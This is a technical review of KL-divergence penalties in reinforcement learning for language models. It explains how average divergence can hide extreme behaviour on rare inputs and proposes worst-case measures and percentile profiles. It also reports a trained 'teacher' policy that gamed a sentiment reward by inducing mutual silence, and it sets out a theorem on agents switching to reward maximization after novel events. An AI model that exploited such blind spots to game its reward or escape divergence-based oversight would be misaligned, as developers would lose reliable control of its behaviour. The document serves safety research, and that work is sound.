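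Even with percentile rewards, a policy stays mild only if $\beta$ is large enough. Matrenok and colleagues show that their optimum approximates best-of-$N$ with $N=1/\beta+1$. At $\beta=0.1$, which they describe as typical of large training pipelines, the optimum resembles best-of-11 and diverges from the reference by about 1.3 nats on every prompt. Most of their best models used much weaker penalties. At 0.003, the lowest value they tested, the optimum resembles best-of-334 and diverges by 4.8 nats on every prompt. The advantage of spreading divergence evenly across prompts is that the average would show how far the policy has moved.

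Among all policies with the same average divergence, the penalized optimum has the highest average score. In the two-type example, it distributes 0.05 nats unevenly and gains 0.10 points, while spreading the same divergence evenly gains 0.04. A developer may be right to prefer the uneven policy if the score is trustworthy on the rare inputs.

Another option is to keep the raw scores and change $\beta$ from prompt to prompt. If the scores on each prompt are normally distributed, $\beta$ must be proportional to their standard deviation for every prompt to have the same divergence. Existing methods vary the penalty for other reasons. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts $\beta$ to each training example in DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Its aim is a better trade-off between performance and divergence. *Ignore the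 KL Penalty!* (2025) relaxes the penalty within a reply on tokens where the earlier model's predictions were uncertain, which deliberately concentrates divergence on those tokens.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) comes closest to a safeguard for individual prompts. Its method samples several replies, estimates the shape of the upper tail of their scores, and adjusts how strongly it favours the top ones. When many replies score near the maximum, it moves from exponential weights towards linear ones, which a chi-squared penalty produces. With linear weights, a reply scoring 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 gets only twice the weight of one scoring 0.5. The method did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But it limits selection when the model is answering and does not change what training does to the model.

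### Why training may not reach the optimum

This all describes the optimal policy under the objective, and there are good reasons to doubt that training finds it. Matrenok and colleagues call the optimal policy "hard to achieve". They also calculate that, for standard normal scores and $\beta=0.1$, estimating $Z(x)$ for a single prompt would take about $10^{40}$ samples from the reference. In that case, the optimal policy's mean score is ten standard deviations above the reference's, so it gives replies that the reference would almost never produce.

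A prompt's frequency affects how quickly the policy's replies to it change during training, even though it doesn't affect the optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simplifies some of its proofs by using a policy that stores a separate adjustable number for every reply to every prompt. For such a policy, the gradient for a prompt is proportional to the prompt's frequency. If a prompt makes up 0.1% of training, the policy's replies to it therefore change as they would if it were the only prompt, but a thousand times more slowly. Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly stop after a few passes over the data, partly because longer training can lead the policy to exploit errors in the reward model. Such a run may end before the policy's replies to a rare prompt have changed much.

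Higher variance in reward scores tends to speed up learning. Razin and colleagues prove that when a reward model barely separates a policy's likely replies, the gradient almost vanishes and learning is slow. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against several reward models. After one pass, the rise in the proxy score correlated at 0.98 with the variance of the scores under the initial policy. The policy learned more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores they had squeezed together than from less accurate ones. The experiment compared reward models, not prompts within one run, but the proof that gradients vanish applies to each prompt.

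Their bound on learning speed uses the variance averaged over training prompts. In the two-type example, the rare inputs supply 90% of that average because their scores vary widely enough to outweigh their rarity. But an input with a frequency of one in 100,000 would come up only about 1.5 times in 600 steps at 256 prompts per step, the batch size in *Knapsack RL* (2025).

Very rare replies are even harder to learn. *Knapsack RL* points out that GRPO gets no learning signal from a prompt when all the sampled replies to it receive the same score. If the reference passes a coding task once in a million attempts and the trainer samples eight replies at a time, a passing reply will appear about once in 125,000 visits to that task. The optimum diverges from the reference by 13.8 nats on this task, but an ordinary run would probably leave the policy where it started. Graded scores make learning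 easier because the policy can shift towards replies that earn partial credit and then sample from those, instead of having to find a one-in-a-million reply at the start.

The derivation also assumed that the policy can change on one input without changing on others, which a neural network cannot do freely because all inputs share its parameters. Beirami and colleagues note that theory treats the problem one prompt at a time, while developers can only solve it averaged over a set of prompts. Sharing parameters can keep divergence from concentrating on rare inputs. Suppose a network could only raise its scores by the same number of standard deviations on every input. In the two-type example, the best shift would be the average standard deviation, 0.129, and rare inputs would reach only the 55th percentile. Frequency would also matter again, because making the rare inputs more common would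 raise the average.

Shared parameters can also help a policy concentrate its divergence. A network might contain a general feature that predicts how well a reply will score, and training on common inputs might strengthen that feature's influence on the choice of reply. The network would then favour high-scoring replies on all inputs, including those it never saw in training, and its behaviour would change most where the predicted scores differ most. A coding model that learned to recognize tests on thousands of easy tasks could also recognize them on a rare task, even if it was never rewarded for doing so there.

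Finally, inputs that are rare in the data used to measure divergence may be common in training, because developers choose their training prompts. They may include many difficult agent tasks that make up a tiny share of the conversations on which they later measure divergence. Slow learning is not an obstacle for those tasks, and the reported average will still give them almost no weight. Researchers therefore have to measure how closely trained networks follow the uneven optimum.

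## Per-input divergence, worst cases and percentile profiles

To find out whether a trained network's divergence is concentrated on a few inputs, an analyst has to look at each input's divergence before averaging. For 100,000 inputs that means 100,000 numbers, which still need to be summarized. The obvious summary is the maximum. An influential line of reinforcement learning theory used the maximum, but its algorithms replaced it with the average because the average was easier to compute.

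### Why trust-region methods use the average

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, introduced TRPO, a method that improves a policy in a series of limited steps. Their inputs are the states of a simulated robot or a video game, and the reference at each step is the policy from the step before. To predict the new policy's total reward without running it, the method uses the states that the old policy visited. This prediction, $L$, becomes less reliable as the policies diverge, because the new one will visit different states. Schulman and colleagues proved a limit on the error:

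$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $s$ is a state, and $C=4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. The *advantage* of an action is how much more reward it brings than the old policy's average in the same state, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. If a training step raises the right-hand side, $J$ cannot fall.

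With $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ is 39,600 times $\epsilon$, so a penalty of this size would allow only tiny steps. Schulman and colleagues considered limiting the divergence in every state instead, but this was impractical because each state adds a constraint. So they limited the average divergence over the states the old policy visited, which they called a heuristic approximation. The limit was 0.01 nats in their robot experiments.

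They also tested the approximation on cart-pole, a task in which a policy keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it. This was the only task where the version with the maximum was tractable. That version learned somewhat more slowly than the version with the average, and they concluded that the two constraints have a similar effect.

That experiment measured learning progress as total reward averaged over five runs, which an extreme action in a rarely visited state would hardly change. The cart-pole policy was also a linear function with six parameters, and changing any of them alters behaviour in nearly every state. Such a policy can hardly act normally in almost every state and extremely in a few. The average and maximum divergence could easily be similar on cart-pole and differ widely in a large network.

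For expected reward, limiting the average divergence is enough. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) proves a similar guarantee with a penalty on the average divergence, measured by *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities in a state. The penalty still includes the maximum over states of the new policy's expected advantage, so a single state with enormous stakes can weaken the guarantee. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves both kinds of bound for language models and notes that the average version is tighter for long replies.

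A small average still does not limit the maximum. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no function of the average divergence can bound the largest one for all pairs of policies. Their proof uses the same kind of example as the top-millionth policy, with a fixed divergence of 1 nat in a single context that can be arbitrarily rare.

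Researchers still replace the maximum with the average. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, start from a guarantee that depends on the worst prompt, then use a batch average instead of the maximum "for tractability". Their method lets training raise the probability of a correct answer further on problems the model rarely solves. They derive it for one prompt at a time and list the gap between that derivation and the batch average as a limitation. The method improved average results on mathematics and coding benchmarks, but these benchmarks do not measure rare behaviour.

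### Summaries of the worst inputs

Besides the maximum, an analyst can report an upper quantile of the per-input divergences, such as the 99.5% quantile, which 99.5% of inputs do not exceed. Another choice is the mean over the 1% of inputs with the largest divergences, a type of measure known in finance as expected shortfall. The *largest log-ratio* is the highest value of $\ln\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ for any action on any input. The analyst can also look at the percentiles of the policy's actions.

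The table applies these measures to the uniform, top-quarter and top-millionth policies, which have almost the same average divergence.

| Measure | Uniform | Top-quarter | Top-millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average divergence (nats) | 0.0138 | 0.0139 | 0.0138 |
| Maximum over inputs (nats) | 0.0138 | 1.39 | 13.8 |
| 99.5% quantile (nats) | 0.0138 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Mean over the worst 1% (nats) | 0.0138 | 1.39 | 1.38 |
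| Mean over the worst 0.1% (nats) | 0.0138 | 1.39 | 13.8 |
| Largest log-ratio (nats) | 0.0138 | 1.39 | 13.8 |
| Mean action percentile (reference: 50) | 50.69 | 50.38 | 50.05 |
| Share of actions above the 99.9th percentile (reference: 0.100%) | 0.101% | 0.103% | 0.200% |

The maximum separates the three policies clearly, but an analyst can measure it only over the inputs tried. For the top-millionth policy, the measured maximum is zero until the sample includes one of the affected inputs. A single harmless change, such as a new reply format for one prompt, can also determine the maximum.

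Noise also tends to inflate the maximum. In the earlier two-reply example, the 50–50 policy's true divergence is 0.51 nats, but a one-sample estimate is either −0.59 or +1.61. Over ten such inputs, the largest estimate will almost certainly be 1.61, about three times the true maximum.

More replies per input reduce the noise. So does calculating the exact divergence at every token position and adding up the results, because this removes the randomness in which token the model picks at each step. The exact calculation requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Li and colleagues store these when the model generates its training replies, so they need no extra generation. However, *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that production systems typically expose only the $K$ most likely tokens at each step, which is too few to calculate the exact divergence.

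The same choice between maximum and average comes up within a single reply. During training, the model that generates replies often differs slightly from the model that learns from them, and several methods discard replies on which the two diverge too much. Li and colleagues discard a reply if any token's divergence exceeds a threshold. They acknowledge that this rejects long replies more often, because each extra token is another chance to exceed it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, use the average over the reply instead, because the most divergent token alone determines the maximum. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes an intermediate approach and caps a weighted average over every prefix, so early divergence reduces how much later tokens may diverge.

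Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the two measures complement each other. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Limiting either the maximum divergence to 0.05 nats per token or the average to 0.001 kept training stable. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together, because the maximum limit removed outliers and the average limit reduced accumulated drift. These results concern training stability and do not show that either limit would catch a rare extreme behaviour.

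A quantile is less sensitive to one odd input, but it can rank policies in the wrong order. At the 99.5% quantile, the top-millionth policy has a divergence of zero because it departs from the reference on fewer than 0.5% of inputs. The 99.95% quantile would show the full 13.8 nats, but would miss a policy that maximizes on 0.01% of inputs. Developers face a similar choice when they use quantiles in training. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets them specify improvements at chosen quantiles of the reward, since training on the average leaves rare harmful outputs poorly controlled. However, a target at one quantile doesn't determine how bad the outputs beyond it are.

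The mean over the worst 1% of inputs reflects the size of the largest divergences, but it is about 1.38 nats for both the top-quarter and the top-millionth policy. When all of a policy's divergence falls on 1% of inputs or fewer, this mean is 100 times the average divergence, so it cannot separate two policies with the same average. The mean over the worst 0.1% differs between these two policies by a factor of ten. Since nobody knows in advance how rare the behaviour is, it makes sense to report the means over the worst 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, as far as the number of inputs allows.

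### Extreme actions spread over every input

All these summaries of per-input divergence miss a policy that occasionally takes extreme actions on every input. One example is the earlier policy that takes a top-millionth action with probability 0.21% on every input. Its maximum, quantiles and worst-case means are all 0.0138 nats, the same as the uniform policy's.

The largest log-ratio distinguishes the two policies, at about 7.6 nats for this policy and 0.0138 for the uniform one. It also determines the earlier limit on hidden harm. But an analyst cannot check every possible reply, and a sample may miss the one with the largest ratio.

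The largest log-ratio also exaggerates tiny changes. Qi and colleagues compare two changes to a token's probability. Raising a rare token from 0.00001 to 0.001 multiplies its probability by 100 but moves less than a thousandth of the total probability. Lowering a common token from 0.99 to 0.80 moves far more, but the token's own ratio is only 0.81. If the remaining tokens keep their relative proportions, the divergence is 0.004 nats for the first change and 0.43 for the second. The largest log-ratio instead ranks the first change higher, at 4.6 nats compared with 3.0 for the second.

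Some large ratios come from numerical error. Developers commonly use one program to generate text quickly and another to train the model. Qi and colleagues found that the two can assign noticeably different probabilities to rare tokens even with identical model parameters. Li and colleagues describe a larger effect in mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with a few of many specialized subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process the token and move its probability from 0.9 to about 0.001. This produces a log-ratio with a magnitude of 6.8 nats without any training. An analyst should therefore compute both models' probabilities with the same software before drawing conclusions from a large ratio.

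### Ranking actions instead of measuring change

Neither the divergences nor the log-ratio depends on the proxy score. A policy that draws from the *lowest*-scoring millionth of actions on 0.1% of inputs therefore has the same divergences and the same largest log-ratio as the top-millionth policy. Percentiles distinguish the two policies, because their actions on those inputs score at opposite extremes.

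However, averaging the percentiles hides the extreme choices. The mean is close to 50 for all three policies in the table, and the most extreme policy has the mean closest to the reference's 50. An action's percentile cannot exceed 100, so any one input can contribute at most 50 points more than it would under the reference. If a policy changes its behaviour on 0.1% of inputs, the mean can rise by at most 0.05 points, however extreme the actions are.

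A percentile profile keeps the whole distribution. The top-millionth policy puts twice as many actions above the 99.9th percentile as the reference does, while the uniform and top-quarter policies barely change that share. If the analyst could measure the top millionth directly, they would find about 1,000 times as many of the top-millionth policy's actions there as the reference's.

### How to make a percentile profile

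The procedure needs a scorer, access to both policies and a set of inputs:

1. Draw inputs from the distribution of interest, such as real requests to a deployed model.
2. Sample $N$ actions from the reference on each input, score them and store the scores.
3. Sample one action from the trained policy on each input and score it in the same way.
4. Calculate the percentage of the $N$ stored scores that are lower than the score of the policy's action.
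5. Plot the share of inputs on which this percentile exceeds each threshold, with enough detail near 100 to show the upper tail.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a fresh action from the reference in place of the policy's, and plot the result as a baseline.

The second step takes most of the compute, because with 100,000 inputs and $N=1{,}000$ the reference has to generate 100 million replies. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which uses such a bank of stored scores to adjust training rewards, notes that developers need to build it only once for each reference model and dataset. Profiling a new version of the trained policy then takes only 100,000 more replies.

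Agents can take more work to evaluate. If an action's score depends on what happens next, the analyst has to return the environment to the same state before trying each reference action. One version of TRPO also tries several actions from the same state, which Schulman and colleagues note is usually possible only in simulation.

The profile's resolution is about $1/N$. With 1,000 stored scores, an action from the reference's top ten-thousandth and one from its top millionth will both usually rank above all of them. Telling them apart by rank alone would take about a million reference actions on each input of interest.

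The baseline is necessary because a large sample contains extreme actions by chance. A fresh reference action ranks above all $N$ stored ones with probability $1/(N+1)$ when there are no ties. Over 100,000 inputs with $N=1{,}000$, the reference will rank first about 100 times, so 100 first-ranked replies from a trained model would not be evidence that training had made it more extreme. The top-millionth policy would rank first about 200 times, well outside the reference's usual variation of roughly 10 either way.

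The top-quarter policy would rank first about 103 times, which is indistinguishable from chance. Its effect appears at a lower threshold. It places about 25,750 actions in the reference's top quarter, compared with the 25,000 expected by chance, and the usual variation is about 140. This is a reason to plot the profile over a range of thresholds.

A second draw helps identify the responsible inputs. Suppose the analyst takes the 200 inputs where the top-millionth policy ranked first and samples one more action on each. On the 100 or so inputs where the policy maximizes, the new action will almost always rank first too. On the others, it has about a one in 500 chance of ranking first against the same stored scores. Two hundred extra replies separate the two groups almost perfectly. If a policy instead takes extreme actions occasionally on every input, the first profile will show too many first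 places, but few will repeat.

With continuous scores the baseline is uniform, like the percentile rewards of Matrenok and colleagues, so an analyst could draw the expected line instead of ranking fresh reference actions. Ranking them is still worthwhile because real scores often have ties. Suppose a coding task gives only pass or fail, and the reference passes 30% of the time. Step 4 counts only lower scores, so a passing program has a percentile of 70. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* also counts equal scores, which would give the same program a percentile of 100, and the reference would reach 100 on 30% of its attempts. Either rule works as long as the policy and the baseline use the same one.

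One advantage of the profile over raw scores is that percentiles do not change under any strictly increasing transformation of the score, as Balashankar and colleagues prove. Two reward models that rank replies the same way therefore produce the same profile, even if one puts larger gaps between the replies' scores. The profile still depends on the choice of score, since another score may rank the same replies differently.

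### Why both measures are needed

Divergence measures how much the policy has changed on an input, while the percentiles show whether the change leads to higher-scoring replies. If divergence is large but the percentiles are ordinary, the policy may have adopted a new style, or it may be optimizing for something the score does not measure. A first-ranked reply on an input with little divergence is more likely to be luck. At a divergence of 0.1 nats, at most 3.7% of the policy's replies to that input can come from the reference's top thousandth.

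Rank and divergence together can narrow down how selective a policy is when there are too few reference samples to tell from rank alone. Suppose every reply a policy gives to one prompt ranks above 1,000 stored replies. This suggests that the policy draws from roughly the top thousandth or higher, but does not show how much higher. If its divergence on the prompt is 13.8 nats, it cannot be drawing only from a set smaller than the reference's top millionth, because that would require more divergence. Its selectivity therefore lies between the top thousandth and the top millionth. This upper limit is informative only if other changes add little divergence. If a new writing style accounts for 60 nats, the limit is too loose to be useful, and only more reference samples can narrow the range further.

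## Why new situations can defeat per-input divergence too

Per-input divergence and percentile profiles both compare a policy with its reference. For a language model, the reference is often a network trained to imitate human writing, and developers trust it only as far as it behaves like the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this trust can fail in a new situation, where a policy can pursue a near-maximal score while its divergence from the imitator stays small on every input.

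### A limit on the worst case

The agent in their model alternates between actions and observations over one long life. Its reference is an *imitator*, a model that has learned to predict the actions of a trusted *demonstrator*, such as a group of people. If $a$ is the whole sequence of the agent's future actions and $o$ the whole sequence of observations, the constraint limits

$$\max_{o}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi_0(a\mid o)} .$$

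The maximum over observations removes the loophole of the earlier sections, because a rare input counts as fully as a common one.

However, the constraint limits divergence from the imitator, while the developers care about divergence from the demonstrator, which can be large even when the first is small. Suppose the demonstrator never deletes a backup and the imitator does so with probability 0.001. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual training measure. Yet a policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the demonstrator. An optimizer can go further and delete the backup every time, with a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator.

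### How a new event makes extreme behaviour cheap

Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method that considers every computable rule the demonstrator might be following. Each rule is a program, and a program of $n$ bits starts with weight $2^{-n}$, so simple rules start with more weight. Programs gain weight when they predict the demonstrator's actions well. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

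Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, and let $U$ be the utility function that the agent maximizes. The proof shows that the imitator must leave some probability on the demonstrator suddenly maximizing $U$ once $E$ occurs:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator. Write a modified version that behaves identically until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy with an expected utility above some target $v$ and follows it.
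2. The modification adds at most $\Delta=K(E)+K(U)+K(v\xi)+d$ bits. Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $\xi$ is the probability that the imitator's model gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant for the search code. The modified program's starting weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
3. Both programs make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.
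4. Every program has a modified version. When $E$ happens, these versions together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the maximizing policy gives it.
5. The maximizing policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, for any observations and any number of later actions.

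(The printed theorem divides by $\ln 2$ where the proof would let it multiply, so its bound is correct but about twice as loose.)

The term $K(v\xi)$ appears because the search uses $v\xi$ to determine when to stop. This term can be small because the target $v$ is adjustable. Specifying a number to within 1% takes about 7 binary digits plus its order of magnitude, or a few dozen bits in total, even if the history has a probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

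If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the switch would add at most 13.9 nats of divergence, about as much as one top-millionth choice, but it would let the agent act near-optimally for the rest of its life. The agent can copy the imitator exactly until the event, which adds no divergence and leaves its whole budget for afterwards.

Suppose an imitator gives a weight of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the demonstrator will fall silent for good after some new event. Under its other hypotheses, silence has a probability of 0.01 at each step. If a policy goes silent after the event, its first silent action adds 4.51 nats to its divergence from the imitator, the second adds 2.30, the third adds 0.09, and later ones add almost nothing. Each silent action moves the imitator's weight towards the hypothesis that predicted it, so the total never exceeds $\ln 1000\approx 6.91$ nats. Over 200 actions, that averages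 about 0.035 nats per action.

By the fourth action, the imitator would also stay silent 99.9% of the time. An analyst who compares the two policies at that point will find almost no divergence, and the policy's next action will have an ordinary percentile. To see the change, the analyst has to compare whole episodes that start before the switch.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The bound does not depend on how many of the demonstrator's actions the imitator has seen. More data helps only because, once the simple events have happened, the new events that remain take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of the last month with the simplest one of your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

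The proof uses a simple event, the arrival of a particular time step. Some large numbers have short descriptions. After about a million steps ($2^{20}$), an agent can wait for step $2^{21}$, and after about a trillion ($2^{40}$), for step $2^{41}$. The two descriptions differ only in the exponent, and writing 41 instead of 21 takes one or two more bits. A million times as much data would therefore add only about one nat to the divergence this switch requires.

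Solomonoff induction has to allow for a human demonstrator who starts behaving differently at step $2^{41}$, because it gives weight to every program. Few people would expect such a change, and a practical imitator might reasonably ignore the possibility. New events in the world are a more realistic worry. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving car developers, who keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

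Limiting total variation instead of KL divergence would make matters worse. Under a total variation limit of 0.01, a policy could take a catastrophic action 1% of the time even if the reference never takes it. Any finite KL limit would rule this out, because the policy's KL divergence would be infinite. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected utility, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the demonstrator.

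### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test parts of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher chatting with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's replies and served as the reference model for the teacher. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Every episode lasted 256 tokens and began with the same short transcript, so the divergence was not averaged over different prompts.

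They first tried the usual penalty on each token, but could not find a strength that worked. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a good strategy, or the penalty kept the agent from learning at all. They then built a divergence budget for the whole episode into the policy's architecture. One output of the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token.

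Three training runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs as insufficiently optimized because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is defensible if the question is what a strong optimizer does with 10 nats, but the remaining six runs are weak evidence of how reliably training finds such a strategy.

An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The 20-nat policy exploited this by sending empty messages, which led the student to reply with empty messages too, so many rewards fit into 256 tokens. The switch to silence added divergence early, and continuing it added almost none. Changing from double to single spacing also added divergence only once, and it left room for more replies. The 10-nat budget was too small for the spacing change or for guaranteeing an empty reply from the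 student, but the policy still used almost all of it to move towards mutual silence, with moderate success.

In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model to the 10-nat policies 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat policies 88.7% of the time, with margins of about 4 points. It also preferred the 10-nat policies to the 20-nat ones 82.3% of the time. These divergence budgets were small by ordinary standards, since fine-tuning runs like those of Sabbaghi and colleagues can use several times as much over 256 tokens.

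Cohen and colleagues then retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the permitted average divergence, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats per token for the 20-nat policy and from 0.039 to 0.020 for the 10-nat one. Despite the lower average, empty replies made up about the same share of the 10-nat policy's replies as before, and a larger share of the 20-nat policy's. The switch used a fixed amount of divergence, so a longer episode only left more of the transcript after it.

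They conclude that developers should watch total divergence instead of divergence per token. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* similarly concludes that, for training steps, a uniform limit on each token is too loose for long replies, because an early change affects everything that follows. The paper sets a stricter limit on early tokens, but this limit applies to the difference between successive versions of a policy, so it would not by itself cap the total distance from a base model.

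### How much of the theorem the experiment supports

The experiment shows that an optimizer can redirect a language model into a simple behaviour while adding only a small amount of divergence, most of it incurred once. It does not show the theorem's event-triggered maximizer, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both their base model and their training were too weak for that. They also did not verify that high-scoring policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward.

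They also could not measure how far the trained policy was from real teachers. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. That is a sensible guess about people, but the base model learned from text, which may include broken transcripts and empty templates, so some of the probability it gives to silence could be accurate imitation of its data.

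Continued silence may also have added little divergence simply because Mixtral copies patterns, without any uncertainty about what a human teacher would do in a new situation. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that language models give a sentence a higher probability the more often it has already appeared, especially if it was likely to begin with. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found a significant increase in probability after ten repeats in every model it tested, including seven sizes of OPT from 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

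The two explanations overlap, since a Bayesian imitator also learns from repetition. But copying explains only why repeating the same reply adds little divergence, while the theorem concerns a policy that searches for high-scoring actions, which may differ at every step even though the policy's program is short. An experiment in which the high-scoring strategy required varied replies would help separate the explanations. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as more common in smaller models than in larger, more extensively trained ones, so this exploit may become less available as models improve.

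The size of $\Delta$ is another reason for caution. The theorem does not imply that a budget of 20 nats is unsafe in practice, because 20 nats is about 29 bits, or less than four characters of ordinary program text, which is too short to write a search over policies. But the theorem bounds the total divergence over a whole lifetime, while ordinary budgets accumulate. An agent with one continuous history and 2 nats for each of 1,000 replies has a total of 2,000 nats, or about 360 characters. A model that already represents the idea of maximizing reward might need far less.

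This doesn't imply that a pure imitator is dangerous. If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, sampling from the imitator might produce the maximizing behaviour only about once in a million times, and the risk comes from an optimizer that seeks it out. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), by two of the same authors, defends pure imitation by rejecting six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, including the "Simplicity of Optimality Argument".

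### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference to the *pessimistic imitator* from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. This imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

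Suppose three hypotheses remain plausible after a new event:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Override a safeguard | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.3 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would give the override some probability, which an optimizer could amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero probability, so no policy with a finite divergence budget can choose it. More generally, if the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given divergence of the pessimistic imitator is then at least as close to the demonstrator. The ordinary imitator doesn't guarantee this.

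To make it likely that the true description is in the set, the threshold for keeping a hypothesis must be lower than the true description's starting weight multiplied by the acceptable chance of failure. A program that describes a person would be long, so its starting weight would be tiny, and so the threshold would be too. The imitator would then have to consider many unlikely hypotheses, any of which could make it ask for help.

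Requests do become rarer, but only in the weak sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over infinite time. A request probability that falls as $t^{-0.4}$ meets this condition and still produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues have also not tested this remedy, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of it. They mention using several models as the set of hypotheses, but are reluctant to endorse this for catastrophic risks without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

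Staying close to a demonstrator also limits what the agent can achieve. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another argued that people can judge outcomes further outside their experience than behaviour. For example, someone might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this criticism and expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

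In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) turn the uncertainty that causes the problem into a safeguard. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a reward of $-L$, a huge loss. After a simple new event, it cannot rule out that the loss will follow. If it gives the loss a one-in-a-million chance and $L$ is slightly over 2 million, its predicted value falls to $-1$ and a rule hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, with a large enough $L$, the optimizing part of the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor has done so.

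This protection may require a very large number of deferrals. Each additional bit in the event's description doubles the $L$ that the proof requires, and the proven cap on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to $L$. For a 20-bit event, even ignoring a constant that raises $L$ further, the cap exceeds 100 million deferrals when the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step. The actual number could be much lower, but no experiments have tested this, and the agent is not computable. The agent also avoids new situations whether or not they are dangerous.

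*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) avoids Solomonoff induction by assuming that the agent can measure how similar a situation is to those it has seen. It proves that the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of requests for help both fall towards zero. The guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation increases. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. At 10 dimensions and a million steps this is about 530,000, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is still weak. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) notes that a capable mentor may be too costly at scale and studies agents that abstain from unfamiliar choices instead.

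*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that developers could already run. The method draws a reply from one of several models and tends to accept it only if enough of the others give it a similar probability. If it accepts nothing after $R$ attempts, it abstains. For any prompt, the chance of an unsafe reply is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. The developer chooses $s$, but nobody has to know which models are the safest. Like the pessimistic imitator, the method excludes behaviour that only one source supports. However, it filters replies and does not train an optimizer. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the method would often abstain.

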